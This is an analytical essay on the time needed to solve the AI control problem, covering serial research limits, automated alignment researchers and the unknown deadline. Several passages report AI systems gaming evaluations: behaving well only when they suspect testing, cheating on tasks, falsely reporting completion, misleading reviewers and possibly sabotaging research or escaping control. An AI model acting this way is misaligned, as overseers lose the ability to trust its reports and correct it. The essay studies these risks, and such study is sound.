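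Even a modest chance that the problem is insoluble has a large effect on long forecasts. In the example, it cuts every chance of success by about a quarter. The chance of a solution within 10,000 researcher-years falls from 13% to 10%, and within 50,000 from 43% to 33%. For a field of 1,000 people, the wait for a 50% chance of success grows from 66 years to about 163. If the chance of insolubility is above 50%, the chance of success never reaches 50%, however long the field works.

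Finding out whether the control problem can be solved would therefore be valuable. Christiano notes that even a proof of impossibility would be useful, because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI system and a proof would make it easier for everyone to agree not to. Few researchers work on this question, and the theorems above don't answer it for any particular design.

### If the first failure is fatal

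Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, give a different reason why time might not be enough in *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) They think people would probably solve the problem without much trouble if they had "a hundred years and unlimited retries". But scientists usually reach the truth by first agreeing on something false and then running into evidence against it. In this field, the decisive evidence would be a superintelligence that kills everyone, leaving nobody to improve the theory. They expect that even after three hundred years of theoretical work, researchers would very likely have settled on a wrong answer.

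Retries can greatly raise the chance of finding a correct theory. Suppose that each theory researchers settle on has a 10% chance of being right, and that they learn nothing from a failure except that this theory was wrong. With 20 attempts, they have an 88% chance of getting it right at least once. With one attempt, they have a 10% chance however long they wait, unless they use the extra time to improve the theory.

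Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of scholars who believed for centuries that the Sun went round the Earth, until Galileo saw through a telescope that Jupiter had moons of its own. This supports only part of their argument. A better instrument exposed the error without a disaster, and better instruments for looking inside AI models might expose a false theory of alignment in the same way. One example also can't show how often scientists go wrong when they have to rely on theory. The claim about three hundred years is a judgement about the odds, and others could reasonably disagree.

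According to a commenter on the LessWrong post *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, however, Yudkowsky believes that good theory would help a lot on the first critical try, and that trial and error without it would help much less.

### Learning from weaker systems

A Lawfare review of the book objects that its thesis depends on several open questions, including what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Most replies to Yudkowsky and Soares are about this period. AI models improve in steps, so researchers can find mistakes in weak models, fix them and try again many times before a mistake could be fatal.

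Researchers have already learned some things this way. Transformer reports that in the 2010s many people in AI thought alignment might have to work on the first try. They were mostly imagining systems that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, and nobody knew how to teach such systems human values. Then companies began to train models on huge amounts of human writing, and the models picked up a fairly good understanding of what people value. That removed one of the obstacles people had worried about, though a model can understand values without acting on them.

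Researchers also misalign models on purpose, as OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to. They call the results "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other species that biologists experiment on. If a proposed method fails on one of these models, nobody gets hurt. Greenblatt told Transformer that basic methods of using AI to help supervise stronger AI had worked better than he expected, though developers had put less effort into them than he hoped.

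All of this lets people try many times, but only on weaker systems. The counterargument is that what they learn may not apply to the first system they can't correct. Even if progress is smooth, they will have tested their methods only on earlier systems.

The lessons might fail if a model behaves well only because it detects a test. Leike thought in January 2026 that this effect was small, but later that year developers and government testers reported that some of the newest models suspected more often that they were being tested. Models were also solving more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which gave testers less to inspect. Models that suspect a test may often behave just as well outside one, but good results are weaker evidence when nobody can tell whether the suspicion caused the good behaviour.

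A more capable system can also do things that no earlier one could. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that problems are particularly likely when AI systems become more powerful than people, because the range of things they can do, including ways to hide their actions, expands so much. A model that behaves well when it has no chance of escaping people's control hasn't yet had to choose whether to escape, which is the choice that matters most. Researchers can simulate that choice, but the better models are at recognising simulations, the less researchers can conclude from the results.

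If Garriga-Alonso is right that no single model will leap far ahead of the others, people will keep getting retries even with superhuman systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument fails. But if many models shared the same flaw, other models would be no protection. Companies train their models in similar ways and use each one to help build the next, so the models may share flaws.

The disagreement is therefore about how likely a method that worked on every model people could correct is to work on the first model they can't. Suppose that chance is one half. In the example above, researchers had a 33% chance of finding a working method by 50,000 researcher-years. If "working" means only that the method has passed every test people can safely run, the chance of real success is about 16%. More years of the same work would raise the 33% but might not change the one half. To raise the one half,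 people would need either a smaller jump in ability between the last system they can correct and the first they can't, or a theory good enough to explain why the method should still work after the jump.

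## Would more researchers, or AI systems doing the research, shorten the search?

The estimates based on researcher-years assume that ten thousand people do as much work in one year as a thousand do in ten. That is true only if they can divide the work between them. AI systems could add far more researchers than universities can train, and these could work much faster, but how much time they would save depends on the kind of work left.

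### Steps that have to wait for one another

Suppose a research programme has ten steps, each step takes two years, and each needs the result of the one before. The programme takes twenty years however many people join it. If the ten steps were independent, ten teams could start together and finish in two years. The number of steps that people have to take one after another is the programme's serial depth, and it sets a minimum time:

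time needed ≥ the larger of (total work ÷ number of researchers) and (length of the longest chain of steps)

If the ten dependent steps take a total of 20,000 researcher-years, a field of 1,000 people needs at least twenty years, and hiring another 9,000 would not save any time.

Extra people can even slow the work down. Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic book on managing software projects, that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because somebody has to train them and everyone has more colleagues to keep in touch with. The number of possible pairs of colleagues rises from 45 in a team of ten to 4,950 in a team of a hundred.

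Ord's 2014 essay on the timing of safety work cites Brooks and gives serial depth as one reason to start early, since some steps can't begin until others are finished, just as nobody can build the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. But he was less certain of this than of anything else on his list. The business examples he knew of suggested starting at most a couple of years ahead, and people who start too early may work on the wrong problem.

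Soares is much more confident that it matters. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Nine hundred of them split into independent five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (More realistically, he says, it would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.) The other hundred are four stretches of 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of these sooner. If AGI is 26 years away, the field finishes with a year to spare. Anything that brings AGI two years closer would make the field finish a year too late, even if it also completed all 900 of the divisible years.

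Soares expects theoretical work to take up the long stretches. Many people can study the behavior of current models at the same time, but finding the right concepts for thinking about minds may take a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished theory. A discussion thread, *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, quotes his description of a researcher having to "retreat to a mountain lair for a handful of years", as with Einstein's general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. That is much less than 25 years, though the 25 was only an illustration.

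One commenter on Soares's note objected that all his examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to divide, citing the speed of wartime technology development. The reply was that engineers can divide a job once somebody has worked out what to build, and alignment hadn't reached that stage. That is less true now, because companies have methods that work fairly well on current models, and large teams can improve them. People still disagree about whether aligning a superintelligence needs new theory. According to an answer to the forum question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, Christiano appears to reject the idea that safety work is especially hard to divide.

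Having more researchers also helps when nobody knows which theory is right. If twenty researchers each follow a different path for five years, and each path has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, though the search still takes five years.

### What fast copies could compress

Extra copies of an AI system, like extra people, help only with work that can be split among them. A faster researcher, however, shortens every step of work that must be done in sequence.

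Suppose each two-year step consists of 18 months of reading, thinking and programming, 5 months of waiting for experiments to run, and a month in which people discuss the result and decide what to do next. An AI system that thinks thirty times as fast as a person cuts the 18 months to about 18 days. The step then takes 6.6 months, and all ten steps take five and a half years instead of twenty. Even an infinitely fast system would save only another six months, so getting below five years would require quicker experiments or decisions.

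MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. They expect human decisions to speed up least, and compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

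Much alignment research relies on experiments that need computing power. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that more chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes a single long experiment finish sooner. Trammell also doubts that a million AI researchers would be close to a million times as useful as one. They would have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of a model can share code and records easily, which should make them easier to coordinate than people, but they also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Hardly anyone has studied the limit on how much adding researchers can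 speed up research.

A recent project gives some idea of what coordination takes. Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and mathematicians expected that rewriting it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, would take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of copies of Claude did it in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code and only occasional instructions from a person. The first attempts failed because the copies lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded once they had a shared map of which statements depended on which, so that each copy could see what to try next. Such a map could be drawn because Wiles and others had already worked out the proof, and nobody has a comparable map for the control problem.

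### Experiments with automated alignment researchers

Carlsmith defines the milestone of getting safe help from AI more precisely for alignment research. He wants AI that can safely do all the thinking involved at least as well as the best human experts, which he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Leike. People might manage to build one even if they could never align a superintelligence on their own. They might also keep checking its work, so reaching this milestone doesn't have to mean handing everything over.

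Two experiments from 2026 show how far AI had got with parts of this research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports the earlier one, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people supervising a superintelligence. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it could.

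Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting the best known methods and reached 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding tasks that they hadn't worked on. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Some copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer.

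*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment on ten specific faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safeguards. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods for a small model. Each method trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on several public tests. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also raised the model's score on a test the copies had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

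Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. The AI's best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults that people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the AI, which could test about 150 methods for each fault and keep the best, while the people had to submit an idea without seeing any results. Still, the AI cost about $4 an hour and the people $150, and giving the AI a human idea to start from didn't help.

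The study's most relevant result for the control problem comes from a smaller trial, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. So a weaker model can do much of the work of aligning a slightly stronger one, at least on faults people already know how to measure. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the score on that same audit, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether such gains survive a lot of further training.

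Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the AI harmlessly resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their AI researchers weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

### Problems with a reliable checker

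Mathematics shows how quickly AI can solve old problems when a computer can check every answer. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that nobody was any closer to proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof after about six weeks of work with Claude, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* recounts that some forecasters had until recently expected the hypothesis to remain unproved until 2035, and that a month before the proof's release the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050.

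At the historical rate, with a half-life of 117 years, any particular conjecture would have had about a 1 in 1,500 chance of being solved in a given six weeks. One success could be luck, or a sign that this problem suited AI. But in September OpenAI had also solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with its results fully written out in Lean. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) called it "an incredible accomplishment". Hundreds of other long-standing problems have been solved since then, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

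These successes don't show that AI can solve every clearly stated problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that in May a Google DeepMind team tried its best system on 353 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The system solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, and left the other 97% unsolved. Models have improved since then.

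The checker matters as much as the ability to find proofs. Alpöge's proof runs to about 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read, and Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of it, but the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. Hartnett, who has written a book about Lean, explains that a checker also lets people break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together with confidence. An AI system can also use a checker to reject its own mistakes without waiting for a person to find them.

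Checking proofs by hand is much slower. A reviewer found a serious gap in Wiles's first version two months into the checking, and Wiles needed about a year to repair it. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will ever read.

Yudkowsky concludes from the Riemann proof that similar methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI's ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Even if Yudkowsky is right, how much AI shortens the search depends on how much of the control problem people can definitely test.

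### Research that nobody can check

Carlsmith divides research by how people judge it. Some research is measured by a number that should go up, as in both of Anthropic's experiments. Ordinary science usually has no such number, but people can do further experiments or check the mathematics, and they have a good record of telling good work from bad. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and some of the thinking about how a superintelligence might behave, people can do little except think about the argument, and their record is much worse. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of judging the rest.

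Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are less hopeful in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Their argument applies even if the AI systems doing the research have no hidden goals and aren't sabotaging anything. Before a company uses its next model, someone has to estimate how likely the model is to be secretly working against its makers. Nobody can safely test this directly, so the estimate has to combine indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

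Combining evidence from several studies can go badly wrong even if each study is sound. As an invented example, suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous model. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. Now suppose they all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten studies will miss the danger when it is false, the chance that they all miss it rises to just over 10%, about a hundred times higher. Studies produced by copies of one AI system are especially likely to fail together, because the copies have the same training.

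AI mistakes may also be harder to spot than human ones. Training a model on people's approval removes only the errors that people notice. A model may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, so reviewers don't look for them. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests from earlier in 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29% of the time. The testers could recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, but somebody reviewing a new argument about superintelligence doesn't know beforehand whether it is correct.

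Human researchers make serious mistakes of judgement too, but Bowkis and colleagues, like Yudkowsky and Soares, think this field can't safely rely on trial and error to correct them. Faster research doesn't help if it only makes people confident in a wrong answer sooner.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. One is to train AI on tasks people can judge and hope that its skill carries over to tasks they can't, but it is hard to confirm that it has. The other is to break a hard judgement into easier ones. Carlsmith is unsure how well this would work, since a crowd of untrained workers probably couldn't assess a new result in string theory, however cleverly someone divided the task. But he adds that at first people need to judge research only at the level of top human experts, which should be much easier than judging a superintelligence's research. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest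 testing AI on finished research projects whose results it hasn't seen. This would give people some way to check its work, but only on questions that people have already answered.

### When the help has to arrive

A very fast AI researcher is useless if people have no good reason to trust its work until the deadline has passed. Let *d* be the number of years until the deadline, *t* the number of years until the help becomes trustworthy, and *s* how many times faster research goes from then on. Measured in years of work at today's pace, the progress by the deadline is:

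progress = t + s × (d − t)

Suppose the deadline is three years away and the control problem needs twenty more years of work at today's pace. AI systems that multiply the pace by 10 and become trustworthy after one year would give 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 years of progress, which is just enough. Systems that multiply it by 100 but become trustworthy only two months before the deadline would give about 19.5 years, slightly too little. At that speed, each month of delay loses more than eight years of progress. Leike's schedule for OpenAI's four-year goal left about a year between mostly finishing the automated researcher and needing the solution.

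Carlsmith expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control could also do alignment research at the level of top experts. If so, someone will probably have a capable enough system before the deadline, and the difficulty will be getting good work out of it safely. A system with hidden goals might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. Even a system without hidden goals might lack good examples to learn from, because alignment is a young field with few experts.

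Moving *t* requires better ways of judging the work, and people can develop those before AI systems are ready to do the research. A company that claimed the help was trustworthy too early would not move *t*. It would get research it couldn't rely on, and might use a dangerous model because of it.

### If capability research speeds up too

The main objection to all this is that AI systems that can do alignment research can also make AI more capable, and so bring the deadline closer. Let *S* be the years of safety work still needed at today's pace and *C* the years of capability work left before the deadline. If AI multiplies the pace of safety research by *a* and of capability research by *b*, safety finishes first when S ÷ a is less than C ÷ b, or:

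a ÷ b > S ÷ C

So an equal speed-up doesn't change whether safety or capability work finishes first. Safety work gains ground if *a* is larger than *b* and loses ground if *b* is larger. If 8 years of safety work and 10 years of capability work remain, safety work can speed up slightly less than capability work and still finish first.

That is too generous, because some safety work won't speed up at all. Suppose people need one extra year to test the method themselves and get other companies to adopt it.

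| Speed-up of safety | Speed-up of capability | Safety ready | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9 years | 10 years | In time |
| 5 times | 2 times | 2.6 years | 5 years | In time |
| 10 times | 10 times | 1.8 years | 1 year | Too late |
| 3 times | 6 times | 3.7 years | 1.7 years | Too late |
| None | 6 times | 9 years | 1.7 years | Too late |

In the third row, equal help for both sides turns success into failure, because the year of human work still takes a year no matter how fast everything else goes. This is another form of Soares's worry about serial time.

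Nobody has measured the real ratio. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast gives a rough idea of *b* for one company, but there is no similar estimate for *a*. There are good reasons to expect *a* to be smaller. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that companies can measure capability by things like revenue, while judging alignment depends on fallible people. Companies can also usually recover from a failed attempt to make a model more capable. Chen and colleagues worry that research on more serious faults could be slower. Their AI could test hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour of training, but those faults may appear only when a model works by itself for days. Lermen, in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, also expects capability to speed up more than alignment, and warns of an alignment failure that people can't recover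 from.

Carlsmith takes some comfort that checking is a problem for capability research too. Models cheat on the coding tasks that this research depends on, and may praise their developers' bad plans. Companies have strong commercial reasons to fix these problems, and the fixes should also help safety research. The limits Trammell describes would slow capability research as well.

The ratio also depends on how companies use their AI researchers. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, argues for directing the labour of the most advanced systems towards safety. If a company devoted most of its AI researchers and computing power to safety, *a* could exceed *b* even if safety research were harder to automate. The two kinds of research would still overlap, however, because methods that succeed in helping people supervise AI on hard tasks often also make it more capable, as another commenter on Soares's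 note observed.

The gap between the deadline and the solution is by far the longest in the last row of the table, where companies automate capability research and leave safety research to people. The objection is therefore a much better argument against building automated researchers quickly than against using them for safety research once they exist.

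## Why is not knowing the deadline counted as a risk in itself?

Even a very long search for a solution would be safe if people knew that they had longer still. The case for treating the missing date as a danger of its own has four premises:

- If people have no adequate solution at the deadline, they may never get another chance.
- A solution may take a long time to find.
- The deadline may be near.
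- No dependable warning will come early enough for people to start then.

If all four are true, putting the work off is riskier than it would be if the deadline were known and far away. An encyclopedia-style article reposted on the blog A Medley of Potpourri gives much the same reasons for not waiting until superintelligence seems imminent. It lists Stephen Hawking and the physicist Frank Wilczek among those who publicly called for an early start.

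Suppose, with invented figures, that a solution takes ten years of work. If the deadline is known to be 30 years away, people can wait five years before starting and lose nothing. If it is equally likely to be 10, 30 or 50 years away, the average is still 30 years, but anyone who waits five years will be too late in one of the three cases. A warning that always came ten years ahead would remove this risk, so the argument for counting uncertainty as a risk depends heavily on there being no such warning.

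### How well the premises hold up

The premise that failure may be permanent follows almost directly from the definition of the deadline as the point after which people can't correct the system. People disagree about whether there will be a single such point. Mowshowitz distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions can't in practice change the outcome, from the moment when AI is visibly in charge. People might pass the point of no return without noticing. When Lifland wrote that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, somebody asked whether that had already happened three months ago. A gradual loss of control would make "the deadline" a vaguer idea and its date even harder to know.

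It is difficult to deny that a solution may take long, even if AI systems end up doing much of the research.

In 2017, the premise people attacked most was that the deadline may be near. That premise is much easier to defend now that Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027. But informed people still give ranges for the deadline from a year or so to many decades. If everyone were sure it was two years away, the problem would be a shortage of time, and nobody would need the exact date to decide whether to start.

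### How early to start

Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that the right time to worry about a problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long people need to prepare. In the simplest case, the latest safe time to start is the deadline minus the preparation time. If a danger is 30 years away and preparing for it takes 40 years, preparation should have started ten years ago.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, repeats an illustration from Russell: if telescopes showed an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, nobody would say it was too soon to think about it. He adds that people who want to wait should be able to produce a schedule of what to start and how long before the landing to start it. If they can't, he argues, they are probably procrastinating.

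The control problem may not give the dependable warning that overpopulation on Mars would, even if the two were equally far off. Andrew Ng's comparison of them, the usual reply to this concern, overlooks that difference. Overpopulation would develop slowly, and the colonists could see it coming by counting themselves, so they could safely wait and let fewer people in when necessary.

Ng has a better point if the claim is that early work is wasted because nobody yet knows what the dangerous systems will look like. Yudkowsky answered this in 2017 by citing three lists of research problems that people could already work on, and told anyone who thought all three were worthless to spend two hours by the clock looking for something better. The record since then is mixed, and some of the effort probably was wasted because many researchers had prepared for systems quite unlike today's language models.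 But early work is worth doing even if it has only a modest chance of being useful, because starting too early wastes some researchers' time, while starting too late could mean losing everything.

### The fire alarm debate

Yudkowsky's essay mainly defends the premise that no dependable warning will come. It starts from an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, published in 1968. They had students fill in a questionnaire in a room, then let in smoke. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. When the other two people in the room were actors pretending not to care, only 10% of students reacted.

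Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look frightened, so they stay calm and watch the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. It works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thinks many AI researchers are waiting for a similar signal, and that there won't be one before AGI arrives.

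One reason is that experts can badly misjudge how close their own inventions are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. Yudkowsky argues that "I can't see how to do this" feels the same whether the invention is fifty years off or two. These anecdotes show that an invention can arrive with little warning, but not how often that happens. They were picked because the experts were too pessimistic, and predictions of human-level AI have often been too optimistic.

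Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Most of them agreed that AGI was very far off. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One answer was a score of 80 or 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to, and a few months later a new method reached 70%. If experts can't confidently rule things out for two years, there is little reason to trust their confidence about decades.

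A commenter on the essay compared waiting for AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the final roll. If AGI depended on a discovery that was equally likely to come in any year, forecasts would give no warning. In reality, forecasts of the time left until AGI have become much shorter as AI has improved, so AI progress is more predictable than the die, though perhaps not by much.

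In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but disagrees that fire alarms solve this problem or that people need one. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even with a fire alarm ringing. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop, all in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. Grace suspects that people leave buildings mostly because an authority expects them to, because the noise is unbearable, or because the alarm woke them up.

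Grace also points out that people have often come to worry about a danger without a single event settling the matter. Concern about gene splicing grew from a few scientists to a conference at Asilomar in California, with other scientists opposing them until the end. A few people worried about the ozone layer before a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported them, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. In Grace's account, concern builds after somebody says "can you smell something?" and somebody else goes to look, and fear of embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it.

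Yudkowsky and Grace disagree less about whether there will be an alarm for AGI than about what people should do. Grace is agnostic about the alarm and doesn't claim that the signs will be clear. But Yudkowsky concludes that people must act now or wait for ever, whereas Grace thinks they should keep reading the evidence and correct for their tendency to underreact. Grace's approach is more reasonable if the signs accumulate over many years. If most of them appear in the last year or two before AGI, people could read every sign correctly and still have too little time left.

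### Did the events of 2026 serve as an alarm?

The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes a warning shot, which is an incident such as an AI system trying to break out of a laboratory, from a fire alarm, which is an achievement that people agreed beforehand would mean AGI was close. AI systems have passed many proposed milestones, including chess and Go, but people had never generally agreed on any of them.

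Several hacking incidents involving AI agents served as warnings in 2026, and after them Dario Amodei called in September for AI companies to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. METR's November report then led many forecasters to move their predicted dates earlier.

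This was not an alarm by Yudkowsky's standard, because it was not common knowledge that everyone should act. But he also wrote that, before the end, people would never be able to openly call AGI imminent without fear of looking stupid, and in late 2026 the heads of AI companies and well-known researchers were doing so. That counts against his prediction unless the end really is close, since he allowed that the signs might become blatant very shortly before it.

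Grace's account fits these events better. Mowshowitz asked, with some exasperation, whether people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. They may have, because an outside measurement lets people change their minds without defending their own judgement, which Grace thinks is one of the main ways real fire alarms help. METR's measurement also changed the views of people who had been following the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

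Grace observes that alarms are built by people, and Anthropic had built one by setting a threshold of two years' progress in one year. METR found about that much progress on benchmarks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said only that the company would soon publish its own analysis. Benchmarks mostly cover tasks that are easy to score, so this result was open to dispute. Even when a company had defined its alarm in advance, people outside couldn't be sure whether it had gone off.

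They also disagreed about what to do if it had. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people respond to fire alarms largely because they have practised since childhood, but no government or company had practised a slowdown.

### What people lose without a date

The most obvious problem with not knowing the deadline is that nobody can plan backwards from it. Leike could set dates for the parts of OpenAI's four-year programme because he had picked mid-2027 as the end. Without an end date, a project manager can't tell whether the work is late. A field that has solved a third of its problems in ten years is ahead of schedule if it has forty years left, but behind if it has five.

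The date also affects which solution is worth attempting. The article on A Medley of Potpourri reports that if superintelligence were known to be only a decade away, Russell would work on an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, because it is simpler and therefore easier to control. Suppose a simple approach like this takes 5 years and has a 40% chance of working, while a thorough one takes 20 years and has an 80% chance. Suppose also that the deadline is equally likely to be 10 or 20 years away, and that researchers can pursue only one approach at a time.

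| | Deadline in 10 years | Deadline in 20 years | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the simple approach | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Always choose the thorough approach | 0% | 80% | 40% |
| Know the date and choose accordingly | 40% | 80% | 60% |

In this invented case, knowing the date is worth 20 percentage points, although it doesn't give anybody more time. The benefit would be smaller if there were enough researchers to pursue both approaches at once.

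Not knowing the deadline also damages the reputation of people who give warnings. Suppose a forecaster correctly says that there is a 10% chance of AGI each year. The chance that AGI doesn't arrive within three years is 0.9³, or 73%, so the forecaster will usually look wrong at first. Listeners who at first thought this forecast and one of 1% a year equally likely to be right should still give it a 43% chance after three years without AGI, only slightly less than the 50% they started with. But people may conclude that the forecaster raised a false alarm.

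Alarmists can also discredit themselves. *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*, a 2022 forum post, called for effective altruism's leaders to treat AGI as imminent. Its author soon retracted it as "rash and ill-conceived", apologised, and told readers to adjust their trust in the author's opinions. The author still stood by the forecast but had changed their mind about whether raising the alarm would help.

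### Experiments on groups facing a catastrophe

A deadline everyone agreed on would also help people cooperate when they don't trust each other. The best experimental evidence on this comes from climate economics, although most of those experiments studied uncertainty about how much effort is needed, rather than about the date.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 10 poker chips at €0.10 and 10 more at €1, and everyone in the group received €0.05 for every chip anyone bought. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. The students could announce non-binding targets and pledges beforehand.

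When the students knew they needed 150 chips, eight groups out of ten avoided the catastrophe. When they knew the number but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. But when the number was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, every group failed, and the average group bought only 77 chips. These students had good intentions, since they had proposed higher targets than the groups who knew the number. But 82% of them bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with 2% when the threshold was certain.

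The reason is that certainty makes each person's contribution decisive. If a group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine members have bought 135, the tenth can save €15 by spending €6. When the threshold is uncertain, one more chip only slightly improves the odds. If the possible range is R chips wide, an extra chip reduces each member's expected loss by €15 ÷ R. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return, so buying it is in the buyer's own interest only if:

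15 ÷ R ≥ 0.95, or R ≤ 15.8

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students.

| Chips needed | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | Decisive if the group is one short | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None |
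| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Cooperation therefore collapsed quite suddenly, between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20. (The results for the first and last rows are the same as in the 2012 study, so they may come from the same groups.)

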